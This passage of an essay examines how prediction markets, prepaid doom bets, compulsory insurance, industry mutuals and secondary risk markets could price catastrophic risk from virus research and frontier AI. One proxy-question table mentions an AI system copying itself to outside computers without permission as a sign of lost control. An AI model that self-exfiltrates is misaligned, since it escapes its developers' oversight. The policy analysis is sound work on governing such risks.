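Hanson reports in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that Bolton Bailey tried this as an experiment, revealing the nature of coin B a day before the market closed. Before the reveal, participants had bid B far above A, as Dynomight predicted, but the closing prices were correct. Hanson accepts that the earlier prices were biased, but replies that the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set prices and before the decision is made. He would announce exactly when the decision will be made and let people with inside information trade.

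In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the proposals that the market favors. This should produce good estimates of what happens without a proposal, because some rejections would have nothing to do with the proposal's merits. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that traders may have no incentive to be honest if the option that looks best is always chosen, and that a partly random choice can restore the incentive. But an allowance market needs an estimate of the harm if a project goes ahead, which could still be biased under Hanson's scheme. Correcting it would require approving some projects at random, which a regulator could hardly do with dangerous experiments.

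*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias would remain even if the market alone made the decision. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that such a waste could win approval only in a strong economy, contracts on prosperity given the bull will trade at a high price, which will get the bull approved. This could happen in theory, but the evidence from real markets is weak. The essay cites Ford, whose employees bet in the mid-2000s on whether customers would like car features if the company tested them. Features trading below their opening price never reached the required level of interest, yet traders kept paying for them. Traders may have assumed that Ford would test only promising features. But Ford later said that some of the features were never shown to customers, and it may have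 cancelled those bets rather than settled them.

In an allowance market, the refund would also discourage the most useful trades. Say a project is worth $200 million and allowances cost $1 million each, so the laboratory will give up if its assessed risk exceeds 200 in a million. A trader discovers that the risk is 1,000 in a million. If she pushes the market's estimate above 200 in a million, the laboratory cancels the project and she gets her money back with no profit. She can profit only if the estimate stays low enough for the project to proceed. The regulator would have to reward such discoveries another way, such as with a bounty.

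### A contract that nobody lives to collect

A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worth nothing to its holder, whether the probability of extinction is one in a million or one in two. Someone who sells it for 5 cents keeps the money if humanity survives and never has to pay out if it doesn't. Sellers will therefore push the price toward zero however dangerous the world is, and a regulator who relied on that price would conclude that every project was safe.

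The usual remedy is to pay the pessimist in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) describes a later bet, in which Caplan paid another pessimist $250 in return for $500 on the same date. Caplan would double his money in 13 years under the first bet, a return of about 5.5 percent a year after inflation, and in less than four years under the second, a return of at least 19 percent a year.

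To see when both sides gain, suppose an optimist puts the chance of extinction within a year at 1 percent and a pessimist puts it at 20 percent. Each would be equally happy with $1 now or $1.04 in a year if they were certain to be alive to spend it. The optimist lends the pessimist $1, and the pessimist repays R dollars a year later if they are both still alive.

- The optimist gains if 0.99 × R is more than 1.04, so R must be above about $1.05.
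- The pessimist gains if 0.80 × R is less than 1.04, so R must be below $1.30.

Any repayment between $1.05 and $1.30 suits both parties. If they agree on $1.15, an observer can work out that one of them puts the risk above 9.6 percent and the other below.

That inference fails if the pessimist can borrow from a bank. *Doom loans* points out that a prepaid bet is a loan, so receiving $100 now and paying back $200 in ten years amounts to borrowing at 7.18 percent a year. A bank loan also goes unpaid if the world ends, so a pessimist who can borrow at 10 percent has no reason to pay the optimist $1.30. An optimist whose alternative is a bank deposit at 4 percent should accept anything above $1.04, since the deposit would be lost too. They would settle on a repayment between $1.04 and $1.10, even if the pessimist thought the risk was 50 percent.

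The pessimist also has to be able to repay. A commenter on *Betting on bad futures* argues that someone who expects the world to end will spend everything beforehand, so nobody who understands this will lend to them. Another replies that the borrower could still earn money afterward, although they might go bankrupt. Collateral helps if the borrower can keep using it. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, which describes a prepaid bet that runs to the end of 2027, Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and said he could sell a rental house if he lost.

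Prepaid bets can show that two people sincerely disagree, but they are far too imprecise to set a project's charge. A project with a risk of 200 in a million would raise the fair repayment on a dollar from $1.04 to $1.0402, while a 1 percent chance that the borrower defaults would raise it about 50 times as much.

In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson proposes a market in tickets to shelters, which people would want during a catastrophe. The price should rise when a disaster looks more likely, but it would also depend on other things, including interest rates, general wealth and the chance of arriving too late. *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore proposes swapping refuge tickets for tickets to holiday resorts, because changes in wealth and interest rates should affect both. Such a market might provide useful information about pandemics, but it would provide much less about an AI system that no shelter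 protects against.

Interest rates might reveal expectations of extinction without any special contract. In the standard model of saving, the real interest rate equals people's impatience, plus the yearly chance that everyone dies, plus an amount for how much richer they expect to become. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction would add about one percentage point. But people who expected AI to make them rich would also save less, so high rates could reflect either expectation. An investor who foresaw a catastrophe could profit by betting that rates would rise, but only if others came to agree with her while there was still time to spend the money. Interest rates could not be used to set charges for individual projects, because a risk of 200 in a million would add only 0.02 percentage points.

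### Small and distant probabilities

Contracts on disasters that leave survivors do pay out, but their prices can stay wrong for years. Suppose a contract on an AI disaster within ten years trades at 3 cents, and a trader is certain that the disaster will not happen. She can buy "No" shares at 97 cents and collect $1 each after ten years, a gain of about 3 percent. A bank deposit at 4 percent a year would earn her 48 percent over the same period, so she has no reason to buy the shares and correct the price. Even if the price fell to 1 cent after a year, she would make only about 2 percent, compared with 4 percent from the bank.

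The lost interest discourages buyers as well as sellers. A trader who thinks the probability is 1 percent would buy "yes" shares only below 0.7 cents, and "no" shares only if the "yes" price was above 33 cents. At prices in between, she would do better to keep her money in the bank. If every trader agreed with her, a price of 20 cents could persist even though none of them thought the probability was 20 percent.

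The solution is to pay interest on the stakes. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) describes a bank that holds the money for both sides of a bet and can pay interest on it. People can also stake company shares instead of cash. If the stakes earned 4 percent a year, the trader certain that no disaster would happen would make about 53 percent over ten years by betting against it, compared with 48 percent from a deposit. She would then have a reason to correct the price, but a weak one, because a small fee or a slight risk of the exchange failing could wipe out her advantage of about 0.3 percentage points a year.

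Bettors also seem to enjoy long shots. In *Prediction Markets and Law*, Rebecca Haw Allensworth (2009) writes that favorites at the racetrack bring better returns than long shots because people pay too much for a small chance of a large win. She mentions a prediction market that gave Arnold Schwarzenegger an 8 percent chance of becoming US president by 2022, although he was born abroad and would have needed a constitutional amendment to be eligible.

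An error of a few cents hardly matters when a contract trades at 50 cents, but it would ruin an allowance market. If a project's true risk was 100 in a million and its contract traded at 1 cent, the laboratory would have to buy 10,000 allowances instead of 100. At $1 million each, the bill would rise from $100 million to $10 billion.

### Asking about smaller events

Traders could bet on a smaller proxy event that will either happen or not within a year or two, instead of on the catastrophe itself. *Futarchy, xrisks, and near misses* suggests using near misses. It considers the lack of survivors a smaller problem than people's irrational beliefs about such risks, which betting on the catastrophe does little to correct. Many other proxies are possible.

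| Possible proxy question | What it might tell a regulator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Will this laboratory report an accidental infection this year? | How well the laboratory contains its viruses | Honest laboratories report more accidents |
| Will outside testers find that a new AI model can help a novice make a dangerous virus? | Whether the model could be misused | Safeguards might prevent the misuse |
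| Will an AI system copy itself to outside computers without permission? | Whether developers can control their systems | A more capable system might give no warning |
| Will AI cause an accident that kills at least 50 people? | How often serious accidents occur | Most such accidents might be ordinary machine failures |

These questions would attract better-informed bets because traders would soon find out who was right. The regulator would still have to convert the answers into a probability of catastrophe.

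For some kinds of disaster, past records suggest how to estimate the chance of a large disaster from the chance of a smaller one. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson 2007) reports that the severity of many disasters follows a power law, which means that a disaster at least k times as large is k<sup>−α</sup> times as likely, where α is a constant. Suppose a market puts the chance of a laboratory accident that kills at least ten people at 10 percent a year. An accident that kills at least ten million would be a million times as large, so if laboratory accidents follow the power law, its chance would be 10 percent times 1,000,000<sup>−α</sup> a year.

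| Value of α | Yearly chance of at least ten million deaths |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 in a million |
| 0.75 | 3.2 in a million |
| 1 | 0.1 in a million |

The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand even though each row uses the same market forecast. A handful of small accidents is too few to determine α, and the pattern might not hold across such a wide range of sizes. The link between small accidents and catastrophes is even weaker for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, deny that accidents with many deaths are informative about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system. A small incident might even make a catastrophe less likely by frightening companies into taking more care.

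Some proxies also have distorted prices because money is more useful to people who expect to live. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that governments will pause AI development. She expects to survive if they do, but gives herself only a 50 percent chance if they don't. If she bets on a pause and loses, there is an even chance that she would not have lived to spend the money. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 33 cents for a contract that pays $1 if there is a pause, even though she thinks a pause is only 20 percent likely.

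Proxies work best for the early steps of a laboratory accident, each of which has happened before. They are much less useful for the disagreement over extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues found that short-term questions would barely narrow that disagreement.

### How accurate the markets have been

Prediction markets have a good record on elections and company sales. Allensworth reports that in the week before US presidential elections from 1988 to 2000, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets came within 1.5 percentage points of the actual vote, while the polls were off by more than 1.9. According to Hanson, these markets were closer to the result than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons, and markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the official sales forecast six times out of eight. At Google, more than a thousand employees bet on over 150 questions, and events priced at 80 percent happened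 roughly 80 percent of the time.

The markets have also made some obvious mistakes. In May 2003, traders saw a nearly 80 percent chance that the United States would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq by September. Hours before President Bush nominated John Roberts to the Supreme Court in 2005, contracts on Edith Clement were trading at 80 cents and contracts on Roberts at about 2 cents. One such miss proves little, because things with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. But traders appear to have been copying news reports about Clement and to have had no information about Roberts.

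Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) says that the online exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi handle billions of dollars in bets every month, whereas the earlier trials inside companies and intelligence agencies were small. It adds that more bettors generally make a market more accurate. Pietruska's *Catastrophe markets* says that both exchanges offer dozens of contracts on disasters, such as whether a Category 5 hurricane will strike the United States before 2027.

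Contracts like these could show how well real-money markets price rare events, but only slowly. If 1,000 contracts trade at 1 cent, about 10 should pay out. If the true chance is 2 percent, about 20 will, a noticeable difference. Telling a risk of 100 in a million from one of 200 in a million this way takes about 100,000 contracts. The successes with elections and sales therefore don't show that a market could estimate a project's risk accurately enough to charge for it.

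Allensworth argues that prediction markets do worst where forecasts would be most valuable. In her view, they work when information is widely spread and not closely guarded, when the event results from many people's actions, and when it is certain to occur or at least easy to define. They fail when the information is secret, when one person's choice decides the outcome, or when the event is a very unlikely catastrophe. She adds that a market in a preventable catastrophe may defeat itself, because if a high price prompts the government to prevent the disaster, the people who foresaw it lose their bets.

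Much of this applies to research risk. A few employees may be the only people who know about a failed safety test, and the decision to go ahead may rest with one chief executive. Hewlett-Packard's market did get salespeople to reveal what they knew, but their secrets were minor. Allensworth contrasts them with a White House aide who knew about Roberts's nomination and would have risked his career by betting on it. The engineer who noticed the failed air filter is more like the aide, since she would hardly risk her job for an expected $3,900. A regulator could raise the subsidy and protect employees who trade, but a company might still have more influence over them.

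The self-defeating forecast is less of an obstacle than it seems. Traders who expect the government to respond will bet on the danger that remains after its response. A contract can also be written so that bets stand only if the government introduces no new safeguards, and its price could then go as high as the danger warrants. But if the government introduced them, the exchange would refund the bets, and the people who had discovered the danger would again earn nothing.

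Her argument is strongest against betting on the catastrophe itself. She allows that markets in more ordinary events, such as pollution levels or disease outbreaks, could help indirectly. For example, in the earlier calculation for a flu laboratory, a 2 percent chance that a worker is exposed to the virus contributed 100 of the project's 120 allowances. If a market on exposures rose to 4 percent after a run of equipment failures, the assessor would raise the total to 220. Estimates for the later steps, including whether an infection would start a pandemic, would still depend on expert judgment.

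## Charging the project through compulsory insurance

A law could require risky projects to buy insurance against the harm they might do to others. The insurer would estimate the risk, charge for it in the premium, and lose its own money if the estimate was too low.

### Adding the risk to the cost of a grant

*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposed charging for risk in gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more transmissible. In 2012, several groups produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. The US government later stopped funding such work and commissioned the firm Gryphon Scientific to weigh the risks against the benefits. Gryphon put numbers on the risk of an accident but could describe the benefits only in words.

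Farquhar and colleagues would put a price only on the risk. An assessor can estimate the risk of an accident step by step, as in the earlier flu example. The benefits are harder to estimate because researchers often cannot list the possible results in advance. When scientists reconstructed the 1918 flu virus, critics called the promised benefits vague, but the scientists later said the work had helped manage the 2009 flu pandemic. Grant reviewers are used to comparing projects with uncertain benefits. They would keep doing so, but each project's budget would now include its expected damage.

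Suppose two teams want to study the same question, one with a live virus and one with a weakened virus. An escape that started an outbreak would cost $100 billion.

| | Live virus | Weakened virus |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | $2.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Chance of an outbreak | 10 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected damage | $1.0 million | $0.1 million |
| Cost that reviewers see | $3.0 million | $2.6 million |

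The live virus looks $500,000 cheaper until the cost of insurance is added, which makes the weakened virus $400,000 cheaper. Reviewers would then choose the weakened virus unless they expected to learn more from the live one. A ban on live viruses would rule out the live one even if they did.

Compulsory insurance would charge a project $100,000 for each one-in-a-million unit of risk rather than cap its risk. Farquhar and colleagues suggest raising research budgets to compensate, so that the charge would shift money toward safer work without shrinking the field. Governments already pay much of the cost when a virus escapes, so the larger budgets would replace a hidden and unpredictable subsidy with a visible one. A private AI company has no grant reviewers, so the charge would have to work through the company's profits.

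### Insurers or a government assessor

Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways to set the price. The law could make laboratories buy liability insurance, or a state body could estimate the expected damage, convert deaths into money and bill the laboratory. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, an earlier working paper by the same three researchers (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), suggests paying the money to the public health and disaster agencies that would have to deal with an outbreak.

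| | Compulsory insurance | Government assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who estimates the risk | Insurers, who lose money if they set the price too low | Official assessors, who have no money at stake and may face political pressure |
| What it requires | Insurers willing to sell cover, and clear rules on liability | A law and enough skilled assessors |
| Deliberate misuse of research | Hard to cover, because a court would have to trace the attack to a project | Can be part of the charge, since no court has to assign blame |
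| Work across borders | Liability laws differ between countries | Research may move to countries with no charge |

Insurance works only if the laboratory would owe damages. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped through badly maintained drains at Pirbright in England. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and consumers bore the cost. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose that legislators classify gain-of-function research as inherently dangerous. Laboratories would then face strict liability, meaning they would owe damages even if they had not been negligent.

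Strict liability does little about misuse. If terrorists made a virus with the help of published research, their victims would have to prove which paper had helped. Gryphon concluded that the risk of misuse was at least as large as the risk of an accident, so insurance that covered only accidents could leave half or more of the expected harm uncovered.

Both methods could also discourage laboratories from reporting accidents. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that official assessors could ignore recent accidents, or that the law could forbid insurers to raise premiums after one. Either rule would protect reporting but make the price less accurate, because accidents and near misses are some of the best evidence of how well a laboratory contains its viruses. Setting a single price for each category of experiment, which they propose to save paperwork, would also make the price less accurate, because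 a careful laboratory would pay as much as a careless one. The 2016 paper does not choose between insurance and official assessment.

### When the damage exceeds what a company owns

Liability has little effect on a judgment-proof company, one that could not pay for all the damage it might cause. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a project with a 0.1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A $200 million safety measure that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage but reduce the company's expected loss by only $25 million, so the company would not pay for it.

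Insurance can close this gap because the company pays the premium whether or not a disaster happens. The table shows the effect of different amounts of cover, excluding the insurer's costs and profit.

| Compulsory cover | Premium | Expected loss of the company's own assets | Total cost to the company | Saving if the risk is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50 million | $50 million | $25 million |
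| $20 billion | $20 million | $50 million | $70 million | $35 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion | $500 million |

With full cover, the company would gain $300 million by paying for the safety measure if the insurer could verify it and lowered the premium accordingly. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company has no financial reason to insure against damages it would never have to pay.

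However, no insurer could cover $1 trillion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that a single company can assemble at most about $20 billion of cover from several policies. All property and casualty insurers in the United States have about $1.1 trillion of capital combined to back all their policies. With $20 billion of cover, the company in the example would face only 7 percent of the expected damage, so it still would not buy the safety measure.

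Trout used to treat judgment-proofness (having too few assets to pay damages) as the main problem with AI companies' incentives, but to his surprise he now finds other problems at least as important. When he wrote, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars and could have paid a $20 billion claim, though many AI startups could not. He also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He thinks they worry more about losing the race to build advanced AI.

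This conclusion applies to disasters small enough to insure. A company with $400 billion of assets could easily pay a $20 billion claim but only 40 percent of a $1 trillion loss. The largest AI companies therefore have too little at stake in the largest disasters, and ordinary insurance is too small to change that. No insurance can cover extinction, but Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely.

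### Liability caps and the nuclear precedent

Because insurers cannot cover a global pandemic, Farquhar and colleagues accept that the law may have to cap liability. A cap makes insurance easier to obtain but can weaken the incentive to be careful. If the law limited the company in the example to $20 billion of liability, its expected cost would fall to $20 million, less than half of what it would face with no insurance and no cap. The government could charge for the damage above the cap, for instance through Trout's earlier scheme of fees based on expert surveys. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that catastrophe bonds could cover some of that damage.

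In the 1950s, US utilities did not want to build nuclear reactors without insurance, and insurers did not want to cover a meltdown. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy as much insurance as the market offered, and the government promised to pay for damage beyond that, up to a limit. The insurers pooled their capital in a joint organization, American Nuclear Insurers.

Free government protection can make companies careless, so Congress gradually shifted the burden to the industry. Since 1975, every reactor operator has had to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the operator's own insurance covers. By 2017, these contributions could total more than $10 billion. But operators pay only after an accident and don't have to set the money aside beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this leaves the industry with a large uninsured risk.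 An accident bad enough to close other reactors would also leave their owners less able to pay.

After adjusting for inflation, American Nuclear Insurers offers little more private cover than insurers did in 1957. Cover under an AI insurance scheme that started small might also fail to grow on its own, even if no disaster ever happened.

### When insurers reduce harm

A company that has passed its risk to an insurer has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it by inspecting their clients, charging careless ones more, making clients pay part of any loss, or refusing coverage. They can also develop safer technology. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the example of American car insurers, which fund independent safety ratings because they pay for crashes.

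Trout reviews research on when these efforts outweigh moral hazard. (He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although it did not fund the paper.)

| | Insurers tend to do more good | Insurers tend to do less good |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Rare and very costly | Frequent and small |
| Victims | Outsiders | Customers, who can avoid a dangerous product |
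| Clients | A few large companies | Many consumers or small businesses |
| Liability | Strict and clear | Dependent on proof of negligence |
| Timing | Harm appears soon after the mistake | Harm appears decades later, as with asbestos |
| Insurer | A specialist, ideally owned by its clients | A generalist, or a subsidiary of the client |

The best evidence on how the size of accidents affects insurance's ability to reduce harm comes from pollution. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to have little benefit and sometimes makes matters worse, while insurance against large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from underground storage tanks, seems to reduce harm. Trout's explanation is that an insurer can learn from small claims as they come in, but it cannot safely wait for a disaster that might bankrupt it.

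Clear liability matters because an insurer can save money either by preventing harm or by helping its client avoid blame. Some cyber insurers, for instance, have hired lawyers who hide damaging evidence about a client's security. Strict liability leaves less room for such tactics because a victim does not have to prove negligence.

Competition can also discourage insurers from making their clients safer. An insurer that pays to make a client safer may lose that client to a rival, which can offer a lower premium without having paid for the improvement. A single insurer for the whole industry would keep the benefit. But if liability depended on negligence, that insurer might prefer to keep standards low, because courts usually judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry.

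Frontier AI seems well suited to insurance in some respects. A handful of large companies run the riskiest projects, and most of the victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders. But the law does not clearly make AI companies strictly liable, and insurers struggle with harm that criminals cause deliberately. The companies also know far more about their systems than any insurer does. The forum post *investigating an insurance for ai startup* calls the companies poor customers for this reason and because they are large enough to do without outside insurance.

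### How well insurers have priced catastrophes

Nuclear power provides the most encouraging evidence. American Nuclear Insurers' engineers inspect each plant and add a surcharge to the premium if they find problems. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with assessments by the government regulator and the industry's own safety institute.

A 1981 study used the premiums to estimate the probability of an accident that damages a reactor core. The premiums implied one every 400 reactor-years, whereas a 1975 government report had estimated one every 20,000. In 1992, an analysis of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate had been closer. The comparison may overstate the insurers' foresight, because the 1981 study appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Even so, it shows that a regulator can sometimes get a useful risk estimate from a premium.

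Insurers' record with other risks is mixed. Cyber insurers coped well with the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, which caused about $3 billion of insured losses. That year they paid out only 32 percent of their premiums in claims. Their losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic sent employees home to work on less secure systems. Cyber policies also exclude many kinds of catastrophe, so this record provides little evidence about the largest attacks.

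Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterward, many stopped offering the cover or raised its price sharply. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers did fairly well because they had long included epidemics in their models. Insurers that covered business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed.

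Trout concludes that insurers price a danger they recognize reasonably well, even when its probability is very uncertain, but fail badly when nobody has thought of it. Governments and financial markets did no better with the September 11 attacks or the lockdowns. The first half of this conclusion needs some caution, because insurance against rare disasters is profitable in every year without one, and terrorism cover looked cheap to provide until 2001. Most of the insurers' successes also concern their total claims, whereas an allowance market would need an accurate price for each project. Trout concedes that insurers would find this hard for AI companies. They might have to base premiums mainly on a company's size and the uses of its products, which could discourage risky activity in general but would not reward a company for being careful.

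Premiums for new risks are also much higher than the expected loss. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few would offer AI companies several hundred million dollars of cover against catastrophes, at 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered. That premium would include the cost of disasters well short of a global catastrophe, the insurer's profit, and a margin in case it had badly misjudged the risk. A regulator that treated a 6 percent premium as the probability of a global catastrophe would therefore overstate the risk, and would require the company to hold 60,000 one-in-a-million allowances.

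### An insurer owned by the AI companies

Trout expects that hardly any insurers would offer much more than $500 million of cover. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026), he describes many insurers starting to exclude AI from their policies, while others see an opportunity to fill the gap.

He would still require each of the few leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more of cover against specific catastrophes. They could not buy it from their own subsidiaries, as large companies often do, because a subsidiary would have little reason to challenge its parent. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government would make existing insurers form a joint organization like American Nuclear Insurers, which would probably charge more than a mutual.

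In September 2026, Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed such a mutual for frontier AI companies in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool their safety research. They argue that lawsuits are a poor substitute because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong.

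Mutuals have a long record of preventing accidents. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged building in brick and paid for better firefighting equipment. A closer precedent is the American nuclear industry after Three Mile Island. The accident happened even though American Nuclear Insurers already covered the operators, and nobody knows how many more there would have been without insurance. Afterwards, the operators decided that they had to police one another, because one company's mistake could turn the public against all of them. They founded a safety institute that inspects every plant and a mutual that insures only the institute's members. The mutual now uses the inspections to set premiums.

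Members of a mutual have a reason to watch one another because they all pay if one of them causes a disaster. Suppose five AI companies own equal shares of a mutual that provides $20 billion of cover. A disaster at one of them would cost each member $4 billion. If that company's project has a 0.1 percent chance of causing such a disaster, each of the other four expects to lose $4 million. They could send inspectors, raise the company's premium or refuse to insure it.

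Trout adds that members could vote for the mutual's board, which is probably about as close as competitors will get to voting on each other's projects. That would help with the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example of five laboratories, the one optimistic laboratory would have had to persuade the other four, which had declined to run the experiment.

### Making companies pay for one another's disasters

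An essay in Lawfare proposes shared residual liability, which would make AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible company could not pay for. The proposal is modeled on state insurance guaranty associations, through which the remaining insurers help pay the claims of an insurer that has failed.

Suppose each of the five AI companies is worth $200 billion and one of them causes $600 billion of damage. It pays $200 billion and goes bankrupt, and each of the other four pays $100 billion. If the chance of this disaster is 0.1 percent, each of the four expects to lose $100 million, 25 times as much as under the mutual.

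| | Mutual insurer | Shared residual liability |
|---|---|---|
| When companies pay | Every year, through premiums | Only after a disaster |
| Expected loss to each company from a 0.1 percent risk at one rival | $4 million | $100 million |
| What companies can do about a careless rival | Inspect it, charge it more or refuse to insure it | Only what the law or the rival allows |

Shared liability would also make more money available for damages. The five companies together own just enough to pay for a $1 trillion disaster, which no insurer could cover, although paying for it would take everything they have.

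But companies with a strong reason to monitor their rivals might still not do it. A company that paid for inspections would bear the whole cost while all the others shared the benefit, and its rival might not let the inspectors in. In the nuclear industry, operators were liable from 1975 for part of the cost of one another's accidents, but according to Trout they set up no effective system for policing each other until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. He attributes the change partly to when they paid, since the 1975 law collected money only after an accident and the later mutual insurer collected premiums in advance.

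If the two proposals were combined, the threat of paying for a rival's disaster would give companies a reason to make the mutual strict. A mutual with five members would still be fragile. Ordinary insurers stay solvent by covering thousands of clients whose accidents are mostly unrelated, whereas one bad year at a single AI company could exhaust the mutual's money. If all five companies relied on the same faulty safety method, they might all need to claim at once.

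Competitors that meet to set common rules might also use those rules to keep prices high or shut out new companies, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Trout would have the law protect their cooperation on safety. He would also require the mutual to hold a high rating from an independent agency that judges whether insurers can pay their claims, to stop the members from undercharging themselves.

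## Letting third parties trade the risk

A project that has to buy insurance will look for the cheapest policy, which usually comes from the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk. If nine insurers think a project is dangerous and a tenth does not, the tenth sells the policy. Compulsory insurance can therefore bring back the unilateralist's curse, with the most optimistic insurer in place of the most optimistic laboratory. This matters little for car insurance, because accidents are common enough that an insurer that charges too little soon loses money and raises its prices. An insurer that charges too little to cover pandemics might not find out for decades, and until then the other nine cannot profit from being right.

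One remedy is to let outsiders bet against the insurer. Legal scholars discussed similar trades long before anyone applied them to AI. Fennell (2011), in *Unbundling Risk*, mentions the sale of unmatured tort claims, which are rights to sue over injuries that have not happened yet. An investor who bought such claims from everyone living near a laboratory would have a reason to estimate how likely an accident was.

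### A bet on a borrowed camera

The forum post *Secondary Risk Markets* explains its scheme with an example. Alice wants to borrow a $1,000 camera, and someone has to guarantee its value in case she breaks it. Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance that she will, so he expects to pay $50 on average and will give the guarantee for $51. Carol thinks the chance is 9 percent and would want at least $90, so Alice goes to Bob.

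Carol thinks Bob has made a mistake, but she can't profit from it in an ordinary insurance market. She would pay him $51 for a promise of $1,000 if the camera breaks, because she thinks the promise is worth $90. Once Bob saw how much she wanted it, he would ask for more. At a price of $70, each of them would expect to gain $20.

The scheme lets Carol make this bet:

1. A regulator estimates the possible damage, here $1,000.
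2. Bob posts twice that amount. Half of it stays in reserve for the camera's owner.
3. The other half backs synthetic risk, meaning contracts that pay if Alice breaks the camera, which people can buy even if they have no stake in it. Bob has to offer $10 of these contracts at each percentage point from 0 to 100.
4. Anyone else can post money and sell more contracts at any price.

| Lots, each paying $10 if the camera breaks | Price of each lot | Total price | Buyer |
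|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 5 to 45 cents | $1.25 | Bob himself |
| Next four | 55 to 85 cents | $2.80 | Carol |
| Remaining 91 | 95 cents or more | – | Nobody |

Carol stops at four lots because a fifth would cost 95 cents and she thinks it is worth 90. For $2.80 she gets contracts that pay $40 if the camera breaks. She values them at $3.60, and Bob expects them to cost him $2.00, so each of them expects to gain 80 cents.

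Carol has paid an average of 7 cents per dollar of cover, but trading can continue. Bob could post more money and offer her new contracts at 8 cents per dollar, and someone else who thought she was too pessimistic could undercut him. The final price depends on how quickly each side becomes less willing to trade as the bets grow. Suppose that with every $100 of new contracts, the highest price Carol will pay falls by one cent per dollar and the lowest price Bob will accept rises by one cent. They will stop after $200, at 7 cents, and an observer can read this as a 7 percent risk. If Bob were richer and his price rose only half as fast, they would stop at about 6.3 cents.

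The price is therefore closer to the estimate of whoever has more money to bet, whether or not that person is right. Over many photoshoots, however, money moves to the better forecaster. If Alice breaks the camera 5 percent of the time, Carol loses an average of 80 cents on her four lots.

### Making the borrower pay the market price

Alice still pays the $51 she and Bob agreed on when the market price is 7 percent, because his bet with Carol is separate. One commenter on the post could not see how the bet affected Alice, unless it changed Bob's mind about the risk.

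The post suggests that Bob could either charge Alice the market price once it settles or make her pay for posting the synthetic risk. If she pays the market price, her premium is $70. She will then go ahead with a photoshoot worth $80 to her, which Carol would have advised against, but not with one worth $60, which Bob would have approved. However, Alice doesn't know her premium when she starts planning. The post treats this as acceptable for rare projects such as rocket launches, because the organizers can cancel if the premium rises too far.

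A large enough market might raise the premium without any such rule. If other people were willing to pay $70 for a promise of $1,000, and Bob had enough money to back only one promise, he would not sell it to Alice for $51. But Carol bought only $40 of cover, so Bob still has plenty of money to back a promise to Alice.

The author also argues that it makes no difference to society whether Alice or Bob pays for the extra risk. This is true only if Bob sees the payment as a cost. He expects to profit from betting against Carol, so the chance to bet might even make him more willing to insure photoshoots. If he is wrong, he will learn this from his losses, which come too late if the risk is a rare catastrophe. A regulator who wanted the market to stop dangerous projects would have to tie the premium to the market price.

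### Buying back the bets and tying up money

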